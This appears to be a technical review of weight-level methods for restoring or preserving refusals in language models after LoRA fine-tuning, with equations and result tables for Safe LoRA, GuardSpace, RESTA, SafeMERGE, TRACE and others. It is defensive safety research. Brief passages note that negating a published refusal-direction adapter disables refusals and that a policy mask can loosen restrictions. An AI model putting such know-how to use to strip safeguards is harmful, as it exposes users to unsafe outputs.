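The four blocks add up to ΔW. CSULoRA looks for a new update X that stays close to ΔW but has less energy outside the kept directions. It minimizes

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²

where the sum covers the three blocks that lie at least partly outside, X_b is block b of X, and λ_b is that block's penalty. The blocks are orthogonal, so the squared size of a matrix is the sum of the squared sizes of its blocks, and each block is a separate problem. The block inside on both sides has no penalty and stays as it is. For each of the others, setting the derivative to zero gives

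(X_b − ΔW_b) + λ_b X_b = 0, so X_b = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

The penalty depends on how large the block is compared with the block inside on both sides:

λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05E)

Here E_b is the energy of block b, E_in is the energy of the block that is inside on both sides, and E is the energy of the whole update. The term 0.05E keeps λ_b at or below 20, so at least 1/21 of every block remains.

Suppose V = diag(0.5, 0.1). The first direction holds 0.25/0.26 = 96% of the energy, so CSULoRA keeps only that direction on each side, and each entry of a 2 by 2 update is its own block. Only the ratios matter, so let the update have rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The energies add up to 25, so the denominator is 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25.

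| Block | Old entry | Energy | Penalty | Share kept | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside on both sides | 1 | 1 | none | 100% | 1 |
| Inside on the output side only | 2 | 4 | 1.78 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Inside on the input side only | 2 | 4 | 1.78 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Outside on both sides | 4 | 16 | 7.11 | 12% | 0.49 |

The update's size falls by 70%, from 5 to 1.51. Its rank also rises from 1 to 2, so CSULoRA replaces it with the nearest matrix of the original rank. Here, that changes each entry by at most about 0.01. Safe LoRA computes a cosine similarity of 0.52 for the same update, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would leave the whole update unchanged.

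Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA ignores the sign of an update, so it would not shrink one that reversed the main effects of chat training.

### Removing whole updates

*Safe Pruning LoRA* uses V only to decide which updates to delete. For each update, it measures the distance d to the update's projection onto V's directions and turns this into a score:

score = (s_max − s_min) / IQR × (d − average d)

Here, s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances, and IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The method then deletes the ten updates with the highest scores.

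Everything in the formula except d appears to be the same for all updates in an adapter. If so, the other terms don't affect the ranking, and the ten highest scores belong to the ten largest distances. Unlike Safe LoRA's cosine similarity, distance grows with the size of the update, so pruning by distance tends to remove large updates.

A variant of the method replaces the ten updates with their projections instead of deleting them. Safe LoRA lacked a comparison between projecting the chosen updates and setting them to zero, and this variant comes close to providing one. On Llama 2 7B, projecting gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.7% and a Rouge-1 score of 31.1, and deleting gave 6.9% and 30.9. On Gemma 7B, deleting was better on both measures. The projection seems to add little, so most of the benefit probably comes from choosing which updates to weaken.

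Some of the other results are odd. Deleting 20 updates left a higher ASR than deleting ten (8.6% against 6.9%), although deleting all of them would restore the original model's 5.2%. That difference may be due to chance. One harmfulness score is 0.79, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. The developers also report that pruning cut the time to generate answers by about 12%, but deleting part of an adapter can save only the time the adapter adds, and an adapter merged into the model adds none.

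### Keeping outputs on harmful prompts unchanged

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present GuardSpace, which doesn't use V. They run several hundred harmful prompts through the chat model and record the inputs to each weight matrix W. These inputs form the columns of a matrix X, which they summarize as C = XXᵀ.

The first step sets the adapter's starting values. Zhang and colleagues split WC into components and rank them by size, assuming that the largest matter most for how the model responds to harmful prompts. They freeze the largest and build the adapter's starting matrices, B₀ and A₀, from the 128 smallest.

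The second step looks for input directions that the harmful prompts don't use. These are the eigenvectors of C with an eigenvalue of zero, and together they span the null space. If they form the columns of Q, then N = QQᵀ is a projector, and NX = 0. During training, the layer computes

(W − B₀A₀N + BAN)x

At the start, B = B₀ and A = A₀, so the last two terms cancel and the model behaves as before. For a recorded harmful input, Nx = 0, so the output is Wx whatever values A and B take later. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and the same reasoning applies to every layer after it.

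For example, suppose each input has three numbers and the third is zero in every harmful prompt. Then N = diag(0, 0, 1), and the adapter's output can depend only on the third number. The adapter can still learn a task whose prompts have a nonzero third number.

This protection covers the recorded prompts, and other harmful prompts only as far as they use the same directions. It doesn't cover the answer beyond its first token, because the tokens that the model writes are new inputs. It is also probably inexact. In Llama 2 7B, each input to the attention matrices has 4,096 numbers, and 520 prompts of ten tokens each would already supply 5,200 inputs. These may leave no direction unused, so the software presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero.

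The method still works well on new prompts if the projector is built from enough harmful ones. After training on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to about 25% of unseen malicious prompts when Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 harmful prompts, but to only 4–6% when they used more than about 220. The projector accounts for nearly all of the reduction in unsafe answers. Without it, 52% of answers were unsafe, while switching to ordinary starting values raised the rate only from 3.6% to 5.2%.

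The finished change, BAN − B₀A₀N, has rank at most 256. An operator can therefore store it as an ordinary LoRA adapter and remove it later, though the file is larger than most.

### Results beside Safe LoRA

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the task score. Only numbers in the same row are comparable. CSULoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA count harmful answers by looking for refusal phrases, while GuardSpace uses a moderation model. For the task score, CSULoRA reports accuracy at following formatting instructions, Safe Pruning LoRA reports Rouge-1, and GuardSpace reports accuracy in mathematics.

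| New method | Model | Training data | No adapter | LoRA | Safe LoRA | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSULoRA | Llama 3.2 3B | Instructions, 5% harmful | 2.7 / 73.6 | 60.6 / 83.0 | 62.1 / 80.9 | 1.7 / 79.2 |
| CSULoRA | Gemma 3 4B | Instructions, 5% harmful | 2.5 / 76.5 | 48.9 / 84.4 | 4.0 / 85.1 | 1.4 / 85.8 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Llama 2 7B | Summaries, 9% harmful | 5.2 / 21.9 | 25.3 / 31.0 | 8.6 / 29.2 | 6.9 / 30.9 |
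| Safe Pruning LoRA | Llama 3 8B | Summaries, 9% harmful | 6.6 / 26.4 | 23.5 / 35.4 | 9.4 / 36.0 | 8.9 / 37.8 |
| Safe Pruning LoRA | Gemma 7B | Summaries, 9% harmful | 9.3 / 23.6 | 70.5 / 32.6 | 33.6 / 33.7 | 25.6 / 34.3 |
| GuardSpace | Llama 2 7B | Mathematics, 10% harmful | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| GuardSpace | Qwen2 7B | Mathematics, 10% harmful | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 10.4 / 50.4 | 3.2 / 65.4 |
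| GuardSpace | Gemma 2 9B | Mathematics, 10% harmful | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 6.0 / 77.0 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

Even the results for plain LoRA on Llama 2 7B differ widely, with 25% harmful answers in one test and 56% in another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that such studies use different layers, ranks, learning rates, test questions and judges, any of which can change the result.

CSULoRA reports the most striking results. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to below the original model's on both Gemma and Llama. Task performance didn't suffer on Gemma, but Llama lost about 40% of the improvement from training. CSULoRA ran the rival methods at default settings, so a better threshold might have helped Safe LoRA on Llama. It also didn't test multiplying the whole adapter by a constant such as one half. If harmful behavior needs a larger update than the task does, that might work nearly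 as well, which would mean V contributes little.

Safe Pruning LoRA does only slightly better than Safe LoRA on the two Llama models, and outside tests of it give conflicting results. In CSULoRA's experiments it barely helped, leaving an ASR of 52% on Llama and 50% on Gemma. But *S3LoRA* (2025), which proposes another pruning method, reports an ASR of 6% for Safe Pruning LoRA on Gemma 7B after training on summaries. Deleting ten updates may be enough for the 100 harmful training examples in the developers' own test but too few for the 1,000 in CSULoRA's.

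GuardSpace's advantage in task accuracy is hard to judge, because its adapters had rank 128 while the LoRA and Safe LoRA adapters had rank 8. Its advantage in safety is more convincing, because the same method without the projector was about as unsafe as plain LoRA. On Qwen2 and Gemma 2, Safe LoRA left task scores within 1.4 points of the original models' scores, another sign that it can erase most of what an adapter has learned. This improved Gemma 2's score, because training had made the model worse at mathematics.

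Operators with clean data have less to gain from these methods. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 on mathematics data with no harmful examples, 8.8% of answers were unsafe with both plain LoRA and Safe LoRA, compared with 2.8% with GuardSpace.

### Who can use them

CSULoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA need the finished adapter and the weights of both the chat model and the raw model, so they cannot be used if the model's developer published only the chat version. They need no training or harmful prompts, so they suit an operator who has downloaded an adapter or no longer has its training data.

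GuardSpace works without the raw model but needs a few hundred harmful prompts and control over training. It can't repair an existing adapter. It suits a company that trains its own adapters, or a provider that fine-tunes models on data from customers it doesn't fully trust.

An operator who controls training can also use a simpler method to keep the model's responses to harmful prompts the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks, one after another: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the ASR from 5.8% to an average of 38.3%. When they added a penalty for departing from the original model's token scores on 500 sample prompts, 70% of them harmful, the ASR was 4.9% and the task scores were about the same as without the penalty.

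On Mistral 7B, the same penalty left an ASR of 46.7%, because the original model already answered 52.1% of the harmful requests. A method that preserves a model's behavior can't add refusals the model never had. GuardSpace has the same limit.

### Does the difference in weights represent safety?

Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and Safe Pruning LoRA all use V as a guide to safety, but V also reflects general instruction tuning and may reflect very little safety training. Hashemzadeh and colleagues tried Safe LoRA on Mistral 7B with Mistral's own chat model as the aligned model, got poor results, and switched to Zephyr 7B. Zephyr has no specific safety training either, and using it raised the share of safe answers by only 8.5 to 15 percentage points in four categories of harm.

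*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. One experiment trained models on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the update that lay in V's main directions. If those directions represented safety, this should have removed the harm and kept the mathematical skill. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

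| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | 61% | 1.47 |
| Full update | 73% | 1.99 |
| Only the top half of V's directions | 65% | 1.69 |
| Only a random half of all directions | 64% | 1.57 |

V's main directions kept slightly more of the skill than random ones did, but also more of the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions strongly affects the model, for good or bad. They also compared the main directions of different updates and found that those from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with V's. Results were similar when they built V from training on safe answers alone, so general instruction tuning is not the only problem.

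Ponkshe and colleagues argue that methods of this kind can reduce harm only by making the model proportionally less useful. CSULoRA's result on Gemma doesn't fit that claim, since harm fell sharply but the task score didn't. However, they tested simple projections, which either keep or remove a direction, rather than CSULoRA's gradual shrinking.

Their findings matter less for GuardSpace, which doesn't use V. They did find that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping internal states, so protecting the directions of harmful prompts must also restrict some useful learning. But GuardSpace can work despite this overlap, as long as there are enough unused directions for the task.

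Safety might still have a compact form that V is too crude to reveal. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) derives its directions from the gradient of a safety example, the weight change that would make a safe answer more likely. Moving a model along 20 of these directions in each matrix restored its safety after harmful fine-tuning. Measurements of internal states can also mix in unrelated changes. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) shows that a plain comparison of a chat model with its raw version also picks up the chat format, which makes the change from alignment look two to four times as complex as it is.

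The CSULoRA paper acknowledges that its safety directions are a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other learning. It describes the method as a practical correction, "not as a formal guarantee of safe behavior".

Pulling a model back towards its chat version can also bring back that version's faults. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to their Llama 3 adapters, the average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of harmless prompts on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%, partway back to the original model's 72.4%. On Mistral, Safe LoRA didn't lower the ASR at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 1 replaces almost every update, and there the ASR returned to about the original model's level. The tests of CSULoRA, Safe Pruning LoRA and GuardSpace didn't measure over-refusal, so their low rates of harmful answers may also come with more refusals of harmless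 prompts.

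## Can a safety adapter be merged back after task fine-tuning?

An operator can add a safety adapter to a model after fine-tuning it for a task, and in most tests this restored refusals with little loss in task performance. The hard part is choosing how strongly to apply the adapter, because fine-tuning damages safety much more in some models than in others. A strength that repairs one model can leave another almost as unsafe as it was without the adapter.

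Safe LoRA and its successors remove parts of the task update, whereas merging mostly leaves it unchanged and adds a second update that pushes the model back towards refusing.

### The arithmetic of merging

The operator trains a safety adapter once, on the original chat model, and keeps it. After each round of task fine-tuning, every adapted weight matrix becomes

W = W0 + ΔT + λΔS

Here ΔT is the task update, ΔS is the safety adapter's product BA, and λ sets its strength.

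Suppose two numbers, refusal strength and task skill, could sum up the model's behavior. The original model has a refusal strength of 1.0 and no task skill. The task update raises skill by 1.0 but lowers refusal strength by 0.8. Each unit of λ restores 0.5 of refusal strength and lowers skill by 0.2.

| λ | Refusal strength | Task skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
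| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

At λ = 1 the model is still less safe than the original. At λ = 2 it refuses more readily than the original did, which would probably mean refusing some harmless requests, and it has lost 40% of its new skill. Setting λ = 1.6 restores the original refusal strength exactly, but only for this task update. An update that took away 1.6 of refusal strength would need λ = 3.2, and one that took away nothing would need no repair. Real models don't respond this evenly to changes in their weights, so the operator has to find λ by testing.

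If the task and safety updates are both LoRA adapters, the operator can combine them without changing the base model. Placing BT and λBS side by side, and AT above AS, gives one adapter whose product is exactly BTAT + λBSAS. Two adapters of rank 8 make one of rank 16. Adding the matrices before multiplying them does not give the same result, because (BT + λBS)(AT + AS) also contains BTAS and λBSAT, which neither training run produced.

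### RESTA's safety vector

The best-known early version of this recipe is RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tested on Llama 2 7B Chat. They needed an update that represented safety alone, unlike the difference between chat and raw weights that Safe LoRA uses. So they trained the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, and subtracted the result:

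ΔS = W_chat − W_unsafe

Bhardwaj and colleagues reason that task fine-tuning produces the intended update minus some multiple k of ΔS. Adding λΔS reduces the subtracted term to (k − λ)ΔS, so the repair is complete when λ = k. Nobody knows k in advance, and they used λ = 0.5 throughout.

RESTA was tested on a model fine-tuned on five kinds of data, which were programming, mathematics, and instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. With LoRA fine-tuning, RESTA reduced the average share of harmful answers on three test sets from 18.6% to 5.1%. With full fine-tuning, it reduced the share from 9.2% to 1.5%, about the same as the original model's.

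The 5.1% figure includes DARE, a further step that sets a random 30% of the task update's entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Without DARE, the figure was about 6.2%. Task performance suffered little. For the LoRA models without DARE, accuracy stayed at 26.4% in mathematics and fell from 15.9% to 14.6% in programming.

The safety vector came from English questions and worked less well in other languages. On Vietnamese questions, LoRA models trained on Chinese or English instructions gave harmful answers 53.6% of the time. RESTA reduced this to 27.4%, still above the original model's 10.2%.

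### Does a safety update stay out of the way?

Merging would be easy if the safety update affected only refusals. Mou and colleagues found this to be nearly true for refusal adapters. The contrast with full fine-tuning is even clearer in their results on Llama 3.1 8B than in those on Qwen2.5.

| Training | Successful attacks | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
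| All weights, refusals only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, refusals and general data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone severely lowered the model's general-knowledge score, and on inspection, the resulting models often refused harmless instructions. Mixing in general data fixed this, but most of the previously successful attacks worked again. Training the LoRA adapter required no general data.

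To explain this, Mou and colleagues split the original weights, W0, and each update into components and took the eight strongest input directions of each. They then calculated the similarity between every direction from W0 and every direction from the update, where 0 means the two are orthogonal. In the matrices with the most overlap, the highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

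A value below 0.1 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an update with no particular relation to W0 would also score below 0.1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical similarity of about 0.016, and the highest among thousands of random pairs would be about 0.06. The measure still seems informative, because adapters trained on programming and finance overlapped more with W0 and did more damage to general abilities.

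This comparison leaves out the overlap between the safety update and the task update, which matters most for merging. Both updates can be orthogonal to W0 and still interfere with each other. Suppose W0 acts only on the first of two input directions, while the task update adds 0.8 to the second and the safety update subtracts 0.5 from it. Neither disturbs W0, but merging them cancels most of the task update. The cancellation is useful if the added 0.8 weakened refusals, but harmful if the task depends on it.

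Even if ΔS and ΔT were orthogonal, most real inputs would have components along the directions of both, and later layers would mix their effects. Measuring how far the model's internal states move is a more direct test. In most layers, the LoRA update was larger than the full fine-tuning update, but it moved the states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

None of these scores measures how often the model falsely refuses harmless prompts that look dangerous. López-Ávila and colleagues found that training only on refusals can greatly increase false refusals, so an operator should check for them before merging an adapter trained this way.

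### SafeMERGE

SafeMERGE adds the safety update only where the task update looks suspicious. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, at the Technical University of Munich and IBM Research, designed it for operators who use standard LoRA tools:

1. Train a safety adapter on harmful prompts with safe answers. They tried 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the safest adapter.
2. Fine-tune a task adapter as usual.
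3. For each matrix, run Safe LoRA's cosine test on the task update.
4. If the similarity is below the threshold τ, replace the task update with αΔT + (1 − α)ΔS. Otherwise leave it alone.

The two weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average, unlike the plain addition above. With α = 0.8, a flagged matrix keeps 80% of its task update and receives 20% of the safety update. Safe LoRA, by contrast, adds nothing to replace what it removes.

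The table gives results after training on school mathematics. Each cell shows task accuracy, then the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe in response to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | No adapter | LoRA | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 24.9 / 7.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 74.2 / 11.9 | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
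| Qwen2 7B | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 60.7 / 18.8 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 56.3 / 18.3 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task skill, and three of the four models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. This was possible because the safety adapters also made the original models safer; Qwen2's adapter, for example, reduced the model's unsafe answers from 18.2% to 6.8% before any task training. Results on medical questions were similar, except that on Llama 2, RESTA left fewer unsafe answers than SafeMERGE (5.8% versus 8.1%) but lost most of the task skill.

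Adding the safety update seems to matter more than shrinking the task update. In another test, on telecommunications data, Djuhera and colleagues gave Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE the same thresholds, so both should have flagged the same updates. On Qwen2, 21.8% of answers were unsafe with Safe LoRA and 12.1% with SafeMERGE, which was also 2.3 points more accurate.

Merging every update is simpler and safer but makes the model less accurate on the task. SafeMERGE does this as its threshold τ rises to 1, where it becomes a full average of the two adapters. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, where the method merged 28 of 64 updates on Llama 2 and 34 of 56 on Qwen2. Merging as few as eight updates removed much of the harm. Mixing the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model, a different kind of full merging, cut Qwen2.5's accuracy in mathematics from 77.0% to 65.7%.

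RESTA did far worse here than in its developers' own tests, removing over 90% of the skill that Qwen2.5 had gained. Djuhera and colleagues couldn't get the original harmful data, so they built the safety vector from other datasets. The loss of task skill may therefore depend heavily on how the operator builds the vector.

The method that came closest to SafeMERGE mixed 2,500 safety examples into the task data. It left 12.5% of answers unsafe on Llama 3.1 and lowered accuracy by about one point. An operator who controls training may find that good enough but has to repeat the mixing for every task, whereas SafeMERGE can reuse its safety adapter.

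The researchers chose τ and α on the same test sets they report results on, although a check with separate data for one model gave about the same threshold. When they chose updates by distance instead of cosine similarity, Llama 3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1%, far below the 73.8% it had without any adapter. It is hard to see how just choosing different updates to average could cause that. The researchers didn't test jailbreaks or over-refusal.

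### Starting the safety adapter from known directions

The result of merging also depends on how good ΔS is. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to give training a better starting point by using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as data privacy or moral judgment.

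They ran safe and unsafe responses through the model and picked the concepts whose average activity differed most between the two. They reduced the corresponding directions to a small orthogonal set, scaled it down to a tenth, and used it as the starting value of B, whereas ordinary LoRA has to learn useful directions during training.

The table shows the share of safe responses to hostile prompts. The models are raw, so the adapter had to teach refusal rather than restore it.

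| Model | No training | Safety prompt | LoRA | All weights | LoRA from chosen directions | Developer's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 90.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

Compared with ordinary LoRA, the new starting point cut unsafe responses by 74% to 95% without lowering general ability. It also reduced the success rate of attacks using optimized nonsense text on Gemma 2 9B from 20.3% to 13.1%. Ordinary LoRA was a weak baseline, since a safety prompt with no training matched or beat it on both Gemma models.

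Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that their method finds safety directions better than a comparison of average internal states does. The difference between two averages is a single vector, so if safety occupies r directions, it misses r − 1 of them however much data there is. The proof is correct but covers only that simple alternative. A method that extracted several directions from the same internal states might do much better.

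An adapter made this way could serve as ΔS, but the experiments involve no task fine-tuning or merging, so it is unknown whether its advantage would survive them. The method also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, which takes a lot of compute to train if nobody has published one.

### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

Merging saves the most work if one safety adapter can repair every model that an operator fine-tunes from the same base, and three studies from 2026 tested whether it can.

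In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made one safety adapter for each of five base models. They weakened the refusals of a copy of the model, then trained an adapter that made the copy behave like the original again. They kept the adapter only in the layers most active on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. For each new fine-tuned model, they used a few safety examples to adjust one number per layer, the local λ.

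SafeGene reused each safety adapter on four versions of its base model, fine-tuned on tasks such as sorting news articles. Fine-tuning had raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.4% without changing average task accuracy. On Qwen2.5 7B, the ASR across two of the three test sets was 33.8% with SafeGene, 37.8% with SafeMERGE and 40.6% with Safe LoRA, but the other two methods ran at default settings.

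These rates depend strongly on the judge. With the main judge, an older moderation model, the ASR was 43% for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and 32% with SafeGene. With a newer judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, only 80 of 2,400 samples (about 3%) counted as successful attacks for the fine-tuned models, and 11 did with SafeGene. SafeGene improved the results under both judges, but under the newer one few attacks succeeded even without it.

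Adjusting each layer's strength, λ, made little difference. Fixing it at 1 in every layer raised the attack success rate on one test set by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. However, all the task datasets had 9,000 ordinary examples, so the damage to safety was fairly similar across models.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, show what happens when the damage varies. They consider a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data, some of which may be deliberately harmful. Their safety adapter trains against a model that keeps getting worse:

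1. Train a copy of the base model for one step on harmful answers and ordinary ones, with the safety adapter off.
2. Freeze the copy, switch the adapter on, and train only the adapter for one step on refusals and ordinary answers.
3. Repeat, so that the adapter has to restore refusals after light damage and heavy damage alike.

They then merged the finished adapter at λ = 1 into models that customers had fully fine-tuned. Each table cell gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, first for Llama 3.1 8B and then for Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model.

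| Customer's data | No repair | RESTA | Safe LoRA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18 / 3 | 99 / 10 | 18 / 4 | 100 / 100 |
| 500 harmful examples | 10 / 5 | 15 / 3 | 8 / 53 | 100 / 100 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 23 / 38 | 100 / 100 |
| Mathematics and harmful examples | 12 / 1 | 21 / 50 | 92 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

RESTA repaired Llama almost perfectly after fine-tuning with 100 harmful examples but hardly at all after 500. The harmful sets also differed in content, so size may not be the only cause, but a λ that is right for one level of damage and too small for another would produce this pattern. TRACE needed no adjustment, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models'. In the two-number example, no single λ could fit every case. TRACE can avoid this problem because its training on ordinary answers discourages the adapter from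 disturbing harmless requests, even when it strongly affects harmful ones. The main comparison doesn't include over-refusal, so it's unclear how well this works for harmless requests that look dangerous.

Both studies fine-tuned their own test models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, instead used models that other people had published, with training methods that were often only partly documented. Their adapter has rank 1 and needs no training. They calculate the average internal state of the original chat model on harmful prompts, subtract its average on harmless ones, and scale the difference to a direction v of length 1. The update is

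ΔS = vvᵀW0

For an input x, the original layer outputs W0x, and the update adds λ(v·W0x)v. This multiplies the part of the output along v by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.2, the paper's value for small models in its main version, that part becomes 20% larger. On a fine-tuned model the scaling is only approximate, because the stored update still contains the original W0.

On eight models derived from Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by 4.9 points on average, and the adapter raised it by 8.5, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. On four models derived from Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuning hadn't lowered the average safety score. Their main problem was over-refusal, where the average score had fallen by 20 points. The adapter still raised the overall average score, but its safety gains came with larger increases in false refusals and larger losses in general ability than on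 the Llama models.

Adding refusals would be the wrong fix for such a model. The Qwen results are a good reason to measure both kinds of error before merging.

Too high a λ can also make a model's output collapse. This happened to Qwen at λ = 1 with one of the simpler ways of calculating v, so Han and Takahashi halved λ.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) trains a network to repair adapters instead of finding one update for every case. This translator network changes a finished adapter's weights directly, without task data or safety data at the time of repair.

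### When the base model changes

A safety adapter fits the weights it was made for. It often can't be added to a model from another family because the matrices have different shapes. Wang, Kou and colleagues limited their claim to models with the same architecture and had to make a new adapter for each of their five base models. Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer between models to future work.

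A safety update can be added to a new version of a model if the weights have the same shape, but it may not work as intended. The update responds to particular patterns in the model's internal states, and retraining or even fine-tuning can shift those patterns. Han and Takahashi compared the refusal direction in each fine-tuned model with the one in its original and found cosine similarities from 0.18, which means the directions are nearly unrelated, to 1.00 in the small Llama family. But the similarity predicted overall damage poorly, so an operator can't use it in place of safety tests.

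Some of these methods need little compute to make a new adapter. Han and Takahashi extracted the directions for a small model in one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor. Testing the new adapter on every fine-tuned model will usually take longer.

### What merging gives up

A merged safety update affects every request until the operator subtracts λΔS. SafeMERGE is harder to undo, because recovering the original task update also requires α and a list of the merged matrices. DARE deletes entries at random, so the operator can restore them only from a copy. An operator who expects to revise the safety rules should keep the base model, task adapter and safety adapter as separate files and build each merged version from them.

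Combining the two adapters into one file, without changing the base model, is a useful compromise because users can't load the task skill without the safety update, but the file can still be removed. This protects against mistakes more than against attackers, who can fine-tune the combined model again. Publishing the safety update separately can even help an attacker. With the rank-1 adapter, setting λ to −1 completely removes the original model's signal along v, which is a known way to disable refusals. The company in the TRACE scenario avoids both problems by keeping the merged weights and the safety adapter on its own servers.

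## Should an operator's content policy be an adapter or a text?

Suppose a company runs one language model for many customers. A hospital wants its chatbot to discuss anatomy, a children's app wants no sexual content, and an airline wants no promises of refunds. Such promises can matter as much as conventional harms. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) point out in *DynaGuard* that Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake, and that guards with fixed categories of harm don't check for refunds.

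For most of an operator's content rules, a text is the better starting point because the operator can change it immediately and needs no training examples. An adapter makes more sense for rules that rarely change and apply to heavy traffic. IBM's policy adapter combines the two. It takes the rule as text, and its weights provide only the ability to apply it.

### How many adapters?

With n optional rules there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 rules give more than a million. But an operator needs adapters only for the combinations in use, so 30 business customers need at most 30. The exponential growth becomes a problem when the rules depend on each user's age, country and preferences. Changing a rule could also mean retraining half the adapters, because each rule appears in half of all combinations.

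Adapters that check answers avoid this. The operator can train one for each rule, run those that apply to the customer, and block the answer if any of them flags it. If they are activated adapters, they can all use the same cached conversation. However, running more checks produces more false alarms. If each of 20 checks flags 1% of harmless answers and their mistakes are independent, together they flag about 18%.

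An adapter that changes the answer is harder to split by rule. An operator could train one adapter for each rule and add up their corrections, but separately trained updates can interfere with each other, as they do in model merging. Pathmanathan and Huang instead train a network that produces a single adapter for any selection of rules.

### How Compliance2LoRA generates an adapter

Their system, Compliance2LoRA (July 2026), works in four steps:

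1. A frozen embedding model turns each policy text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. There are eight policies on kinds of harm, such as self-harm and privacy, and a ninth text for harmless requests.
2. A small attention network combines the embeddings into one. A mask hides the policies that the operator has switched off, so they contribute nothing.
3. A second network turns the combined embedding into the LoRA matrices A and B for seven weight matrices.
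4. The software adds the products BA to the answering model, which stays frozen. All layers receive the same A and B, so the network has to produce only one set.

The prompt itself contains no policy text, so the model's knowledge of the rules has to come from the adapter.

Training requires examples of how the model responds with and without a rule. For each harmful prompt, Pathmanathan and Huang collected four responses from the original model: one with all the policies in the prompt, one with all except the relevant policy, one with only the relevant policy, and one with none. They then removed the policy text and trained the two networks to reproduce each response when the mask matched the policies that had been in the prompt.

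A second round of training used DPO, the preference method behind MidPO. The preferred response is the one written with the relevant rule when that rule is on, and the other response when it is off. The adapter therefore learns to ignore a rule as well as to follow it, so anyone who controls the mask can loosen the model's restrictions.

The table gives the results with all rules on. Llama Guard 3 judged which responses were safe.

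| Method | Safe responses, 1.5B model | Safe responses, 7B model | Tokens per query, 7B model | Models needed for n rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8% | 80.0% | – | 1 |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 2,082 | 1 |
| Separate training for each combination | 84.5% | 97.0% | 633 | 2ⁿ |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% | 577 | 1 |

On the 7B model, Compliance2LoRA scores only 0.6 points higher than separate training, but it does so with one model. It scores 4 points higher than the prompt. None of these scores measures over-refusal.

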